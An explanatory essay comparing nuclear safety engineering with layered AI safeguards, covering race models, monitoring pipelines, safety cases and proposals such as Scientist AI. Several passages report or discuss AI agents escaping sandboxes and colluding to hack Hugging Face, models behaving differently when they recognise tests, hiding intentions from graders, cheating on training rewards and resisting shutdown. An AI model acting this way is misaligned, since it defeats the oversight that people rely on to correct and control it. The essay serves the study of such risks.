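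JASON (2016), a group of scientists who advise the American government, reviewed a plan to replace several warheads with common designs. For one of them, officials had come to prefer insensitive explosive, but the pit they meant to reuse had been designed for the conventional kind and still constrained the design. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* considers most of the Drell panel's concerns resolved, partly because the military retired older weapons. It recommends further retirements and safer handling as the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk.

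### Too complex to hand over

Countries sometimes have good reason to make a rival's weapons safer, since an accidental launch could hit them. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some states but not others. The main factor in his explanation is the technology's complexity.

Engineers can share a simple device by describing it. In the early 1960s American engineers fitted nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks that kept anyone without the code from using the weapon. The first ones were little more than combination locks. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. Once Soviet engineers knew what the lock was for, they could design their own, and neither country needed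 to see the other's warheads.

Later versions of the lock were built deep into the warhead, so that a thief who tried to bypass it would disable the weapon. A description of such a device is of limited use without what Ding and others call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain by doing the work and can hardly write down. To pass it on, specialists from both sides must meet repeatedly to discuss how the lock fits the weapon. Each meeting can reveal how the warhead works, where it is weak, or how to defeat the lock. The donor risks helping its rival build better weapons, and the recipient risks exposing secrets about its own.

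Ding compares the Soviet case with three later ones. The United States declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan in the early 2000s. It gave Pakistan help that revealed less, including equipment for guarding its sites. Pakistan also had reason to be cautious, because a country that does not fully understand a foreign lock cannot be sure that it contains no hidden off switch. Cooperation with Russia in the 1990s went much further. Weapons scientists from the two countries had already worked together on measuring each other's nuclear tests, which had built the trust needed for closer contact.

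Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer an enemy, while accusations of Chinese spying were damaging relations with Beijing by the end of the decade. But complexity helps explain the Soviet case, which politics alone does not. The help was simple enough to give in a speech, and the United States gave it within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were about as bad as they could be.

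RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the locks for American dealings with China over AI: contact between experts has to begin long before it is needed, and sharing technical methods may also help a rival advance. RAND therefore suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer, because these can be described without revealing the technology. Such contact is fragile. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has derailed official Chinese-American engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

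A fuller measure can be simpler than a partial one. The advice to store less of a chemical, for example, takes one sentence to explain, and the recipient can follow it without revealing anything. Ding's obstacle applies to measures that depend on the inner workings of the thing they protect.

### Racing against a rival

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the effect of rivalry into a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They had AI developers in mind, but the mathematics fits any race in which safety slows the runners down. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

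c − s

wins. Its product then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. It depends on what the teams know:

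- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so any larger result counts as 1. The third formula is the easiest to check. To overtake, the second team must accept a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it does so. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, that is, as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the second team to overtake.

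With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous in every row. Adding teams can also raise the risk, which goes from 50% to 80% when there are five teams that are full enemies and know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also tends to increase the risk. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows its lead is small. But in the last column, teams that know both capabilities face less risk than teams that know only their own. The danger shrinks when μ is large, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

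In this model, risk falls when teams give up less capability for safety. Suppose a full unit of safety reduces a team's capability by only half a unit. The ranking then depends on c − s/2, or equivalently on 2c − s, so the race is the same as one with twice the spread of capabilities. Two full enemies with no information about capabilities would raise their safety from 0.5 to 1, and the risk would fall from 50% to zero.

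That result depends on the restrictive assumption that a team that has reached full safety cannot use further savings to go faster. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues later studied races in which each rival chooses its performance as well as its safety, and higher performance makes an accident more likely. A safety improvement then makes higher performance less dangerous, so rivals may respond by increasing performance. They show that this can cancel the benefit or even outweigh it.

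A simplified version shows how the benefit can disappear. Two companies choose speeds v and w. The first wins with probability v/(v + w), and its product then fails disastrously with probability v/k, where a larger k means better safety technology. It therefore chooses v to maximise

v/(v + w) × (1 − v/k)

If both companies reason this way, each chooses v = k/3, so the chance of disaster, v/k, is one-third whatever k is. If technology makes every speed twice as safe, both companies go twice as fast and the risk stays the same.

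A safety measure can also raise the overall risk by making it more attractive to rush. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 million, and each can wait or rush. If both wait, there is no danger and each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 million on average. If only one rushes, it wins, but there is a 60% chance that a disaster destroys the whole prize. Rushing alone is therefore worth $40 million on average, so if both companies are waiting, neither has a reason to change. Then a new safety measure cuts the chance of disaster to 30%, and rushing alone becomes worth $70 million. A company that waits while the other rushes gets nothing, so both rush. Each can now expect only $35 million, and the actual chance of disaster has risen from zero to 30%.

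In this example, a waiting company is tempted to rush only if the chance of disaster from rushing is below 50%. A safety measure therefore does the most harm when it brings the risk just below that level. A complete measure does no harm, because both companies can then rush safely. This is an argument against some partial measures, but only where a large danger was holding rivals back.

Whether companies wait also depends on who bears the loss. If a company that causes a disaster must pay $100 million in damages as well as losing the prize, rushing alone at a 30% risk is worth $70 million − $30 million = $40 million, and waiting together is stable again. Real companies may also misjudge the risk, or care about the outcome even if they don't win the prize.

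How strongly people respond to added safety depends on how much they gain from speed. Electronic stability control might have encouraged drivers to take bends faster, but it still made fatal crashes rarer. Drivers save only a few minutes by going faster, whereas the companies in the model compete for a prize that only one can win.

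## How far does the comparison hold for AI systems?

AI developers now protect their models much as engineers protect reactors, by surrounding one hazard with several partial measures. The way engineers calculate the combined reliability of layers also applies well to AI, as does the warning that one fault can defeat several layers at once. The comparison is weaker for complete measures, because nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour as reliably as physicists predict decay heat, and a model can change in response to its own safeguards.

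### The layers around a model

A large AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on a task. An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by running programs or sending messages.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes four layers of protection in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each has a rough equivalent in a reactor:

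| Layer | What it does | Reactor equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains the model to behave as its developers intend | Sound design and materials |
| Sandboxing | Confines the model to isolated computers with few privileges | Containment building |
| Blocking safeguards | Stop dangerous requests, answers or actions | Automatic trips |
| Monitoring | Checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble | Instruments and operators |

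During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring and keeps the model off the live internet. Once employees or customers use the model, it needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and blocking safeguards.

Developers can also limit who uses a model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as hacking. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires them during development. In July 2026 OpenAI paused its own employees' access to a model built for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had failed in ways that the tests before its internal release did not cover.

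OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several stages in the monitoring layer. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If its staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

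Stopping a model can take much less time than detecting that it needs to be stopped. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, says that OpenAI can halt further output within 35 seconds of an order. A reactor's trip logic goes from measurement to scram in seconds without human approval. OpenAI's monitoring could take an hour to reach the same point, during which an agent can do a lot.

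### What the layers cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If the monitored models accounted for half the computing a developer uses to run its models, that total would rise by about 10%. The estimate leaves out staff time and delay. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from the stricter security it introduced in the summer of 2026, when it also paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks.

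Another drawback of filters is that they refuse some harmless requests. If 100 out of a million requests were dangerous, a filter that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 105 wrong refusals for every correct one, even though the filter classifies 99% of all requests correctly.

A second check on the blocked requests can reduce the number of harmless ones stopped. If it releases 95% of the harmless requests and wrongly releases 5% of the dangerous ones, the two stages together stop about 90 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones. The second check can be expensive to run because it examines only 1% of the traffic. OpenAI's monitoring limits its expensive check in the same way. Adding the second check means missing a few more dangerous requests, a tradeoff also found in the voting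 rules for reactor sensors.

### Safety cases for AI

A developer with four layers still has to show that together they are enough. It can do this with a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. The first is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. This comes closest to inherent safety, since a model too weak to do much damage needs no safeguards, but the argument no longer holds once models become capable enough. A developer then has to rely on other arguments, such as the strength of its control measures, which are engineered systems and can fail.

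In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

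The guidelines are still fairly specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they call for developers to avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks, track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover a model in use.

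IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The reviewers would not be fully independent, because they would all read the same document and work for the same company. The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time. This makes the pause fail-safe against an absent or overloaded operator, unlike a rule that relies on someone to press pause.

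### Do the layers fail independently?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out how far alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They took seven techniques and judged each against seven conditions that might defeat it:

- developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs in money or performance
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly
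- models learn early in training to appear aligned when they are not
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

Their table gives these totals:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
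|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
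| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then train on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

The three cheapest training methods, listed first in the table, share the five weaknesses that defeat human feedback on its own. Adding the other two methods to human feedback therefore covers none of these weaknesses, much like adding a third identical valve. Debate and representation engineering complement each other far better. If debate proves affordable, at least one of them should work under every condition except the last.

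These are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measured failure rates, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A simple count also treats every condition as equally likely. Most importantly, Dung and Mai left out monitoring and containment, which they think could add a lot to a layered defence because these methods work so differently from training.

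Events in 2026 tested some of those other layers. OpenAI's models twice got past measures meant to contain them, and in July a group of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers the July incident. For the investigation, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

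Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been in contact with one another. A risk estimate that treated each agent as a separate trial would have missed what they could do as a group. Identical pumps may share a defect, but unlike agents, they do not share information or divide up work.

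The incident was only partly a common-cause failure, because OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. As at Bhopal, a risk estimate that counted layers not fully in place would have been wrong. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and by November it was monitoring every internal use of a model with tools.

### Guaranteed safe AI

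"Guaranteed safe AI" is meant to replace some of this uncertainty with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines it by three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states the property the system must have. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

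In a simple case, an AI controller fills a petrol tank. The specification might be that the tank never goes above 95% full, and the world model would describe the pump, valve and flow. If engineers are unsure how fast the pump can run, they can assume a speed higher than it could ever reach, so that any error is on the safe side. The verifier would check that no sequence of commands from the controller can overfill the tank, or put an upper limit on the probability of overfilling.

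If this worked, it would be a complete measure against overfilling by the controller, but it would not prevent accidents that the specification leaves out, such as the controller draining the tank onto the ground. Dung and Mai make the same point about mathematical guarantees in general. They add that a provably safe system may perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. Let g be the guaranteed limit on the chance of harm, m the chance that the model leaves out something important, and d the chance of harm if it does. The overall chance of harm is then at most

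g + m × d

Suppose a system is guaranteed to have a risk of harm of 1 in a million, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the guarantee has a serious omission and a 1-in-10 chance that such an omission leads to harm. The total risk is 0.000001 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about a hundred times the guaranteed figure, and a better proof would hardly change it.

The main open question is whether anyone can build good enough world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the research on their safety and warns that accurate predictions do not make a model safe. An error in the model's observations, memory or planning can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates.

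The proposal's supporters reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the use in question. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn a predictive model along with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that such simplification introduces. That makes the idea credible for a tank or a robot in a known workplace, but much less so for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to predict what those people do next.

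### Scientist AI

Another proposal would remove a hazard instead of proving that a system controls it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that agents trained to pursue goals may deceive people or resist being switched off. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state an estimate of how uncertain each answer is.

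A system that pursues no goals has no reason to deceive anyone. In the IAEA's terms, this would be an inherent characteristic, like the absence of combustible material in a plant that cannot catch fire. Whether a capable system would really have no goals is an open question. Dung and Mai point out that goal-seeking might emerge by itself in any sufficiently capable system. They also note that a very capable system with no goals could still do harm, because people could misuse it or be manipulated by its answers.

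Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail around ordinary agents. For example, it might estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. This would be a partial measure because the agent would still have its goals, so the hazard would remain. Safety would depend on how well the guardrail worked.

Dung and Mai stress the design's cost more than its other weaknesses. The full design requires training a model from scratch with a different method, and they expect that model to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. A company that adopted the design could fall behind, so they suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to try it. The design may never be adopted, just as the PIUS reactor never found a first customer.

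### Could partial measures make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that partial measures may do harm by working for a while. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Someone who gives her chalk for a better grip helps her climb higher, so she falls further. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
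2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

A small model shows when this could be true. Let the damage from a failure be 1 unit in the first year and double every year after that. Let h be the chance of failure in each year, and assume that development ends after the first failure or after ten years. The expected damage is then

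h × [1 + 2(1 − h) + (2(1 − h))² + … + (2(1 − h))⁹]

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of a failure within ten years | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 36 |
| 10% | 65% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

Safety measures that reduce the yearly chance from 50% to 20% make the expected damage seven times worse. They are better than no measures only if they bring the chance below about 0.5%. In the race between two companies, a moderate safety improvement also did harm, while a complete one did not.

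The lower rows of the table describe cases in which the argument's first premise would be false. Cappelen and colleagues call the reply that rejects this premise "optimism", and they doubt that safety can become good enough. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Each further step towards perfection is also harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helps to improve the safeguards, its ability to do harm may at times outpace them.

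In *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that making failure inevitable assumes the conclusion. That objection is fair for a period of ten years but less so for a very long one, because a constant 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. In *AI Survival Stories*, a later exchange about their own work on AI and human survival, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they have thousands of years in mind. But it is a strong assumption that the chance would stay constant for a thousand years.

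A second reply, mitigation, accepts that a failure will come and tries to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues concede that this can work. For example, handholds on the cliff would make a fall less likely and also let the climber slow herself if she slipped. But they object that mitigation has the same limits as prevention, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone.

Other replies consider what happens after the first failure. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, saving the village means that the first successful attack will be a larger one, but it is still right to save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept the example but doubt that AI is like it, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen whether or not the first is prevented.

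People may also learn from an early failure and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This answer is weak because it treats each climb as a fresh start, even though people can learn from earlier ones. OpenAI, for example, added monitoring and isolation after the Hugging Face attack, which was far below the paper's threshold for a failure. But one of the investigators was less reassured, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

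The third premise is the easiest to avoid in practice, since it fails for any measure that slows AI down. Another reader objected that the paper ignores the most prominent safety proposal, pausing development. In the model above, if measures cut the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 20% and also slow the growth in damage from 100% to 10% a year, the expected damage falls from 5 to 1.2.

The argument therefore applies mainly to measures that make AI easier to sell or to develop further. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, observe that alignment has commercial value as well as safety value. They advise governments and other public-interest bodies to target their support at work that reduces accidents or misuse.

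### Where AI differs from a reactor

Cappelen and colleagues think at first sight that their argument does not extend to nuclear safety, but they leave the question open. A reactor's licence limits its power, and better control rods do not make the reactor larger. Partial measures are safer to rely on when the hazard stays the same size. If the damage in the model stays at 1 unit instead of doubling, the expected damage equals the chance of a failure, so every reduction in that chance helps.

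Reactor engineers can also calculate the hazard in advance. For any conventional reactor, the Way–Wigner formula gives the decay heat a day after shutdown to within a few tenths of a per cent of full power. AI developers have no such formula for how a new model will behave, so they test it to find out. OpenAI's tests in 2026 missed failures that appeared once its staff used the model.

A successful test is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a physical device such as a valve. The sodium in EBR-II expanded in the same way whether or not engineers were running a test, but a model may behave differently if it recognises one. OpenAI therefore asks developers in its guidelines to track how often this happens.

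Safeguards can also weaken one another through training. Monitoring depends partly on reading a model's written reasoning. If an automated grader sees that reasoning and penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still act on them. Under the guidelines, automated graders therefore don't see this reasoning. Dung and Mai raise a similar worry that representation engineering could train a model to deceive more effectively. Reactors don't have this problem, because their physical processes don't learn from being measured.

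An AI agent searching for a way round its restrictions is more like a saboteur than an accident, because it can pick out the weakest layer, even if it is only optimizing for a higher score. Engineers who protect plants against attack rely on testing by skilled opponents. OpenAI similarly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own sandboxes.

AI systems are easier to fix after deployment than reactors. A developer can correct a model or a filter once and install the new version everywhere within days, but nobody can widen the pipes in a finished plant. This advantage disappears if outsiders already have copies of the model.

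### What developers have committed to

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the race models predict, since a developer that is only slightly ahead has the most to lose by waiting.

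After the summer's incidents, the companies slowed down at times. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

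OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later proposed shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit. Because the standards would apply to everyone, a cautious company would not fall behind a reckless one.

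The limit needs a measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the N successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A reactor's thermal power limit works because an inspector can measure the heat. The proposal does not yet have an equivalent measurement, and it does not settle who would enforce the limits.
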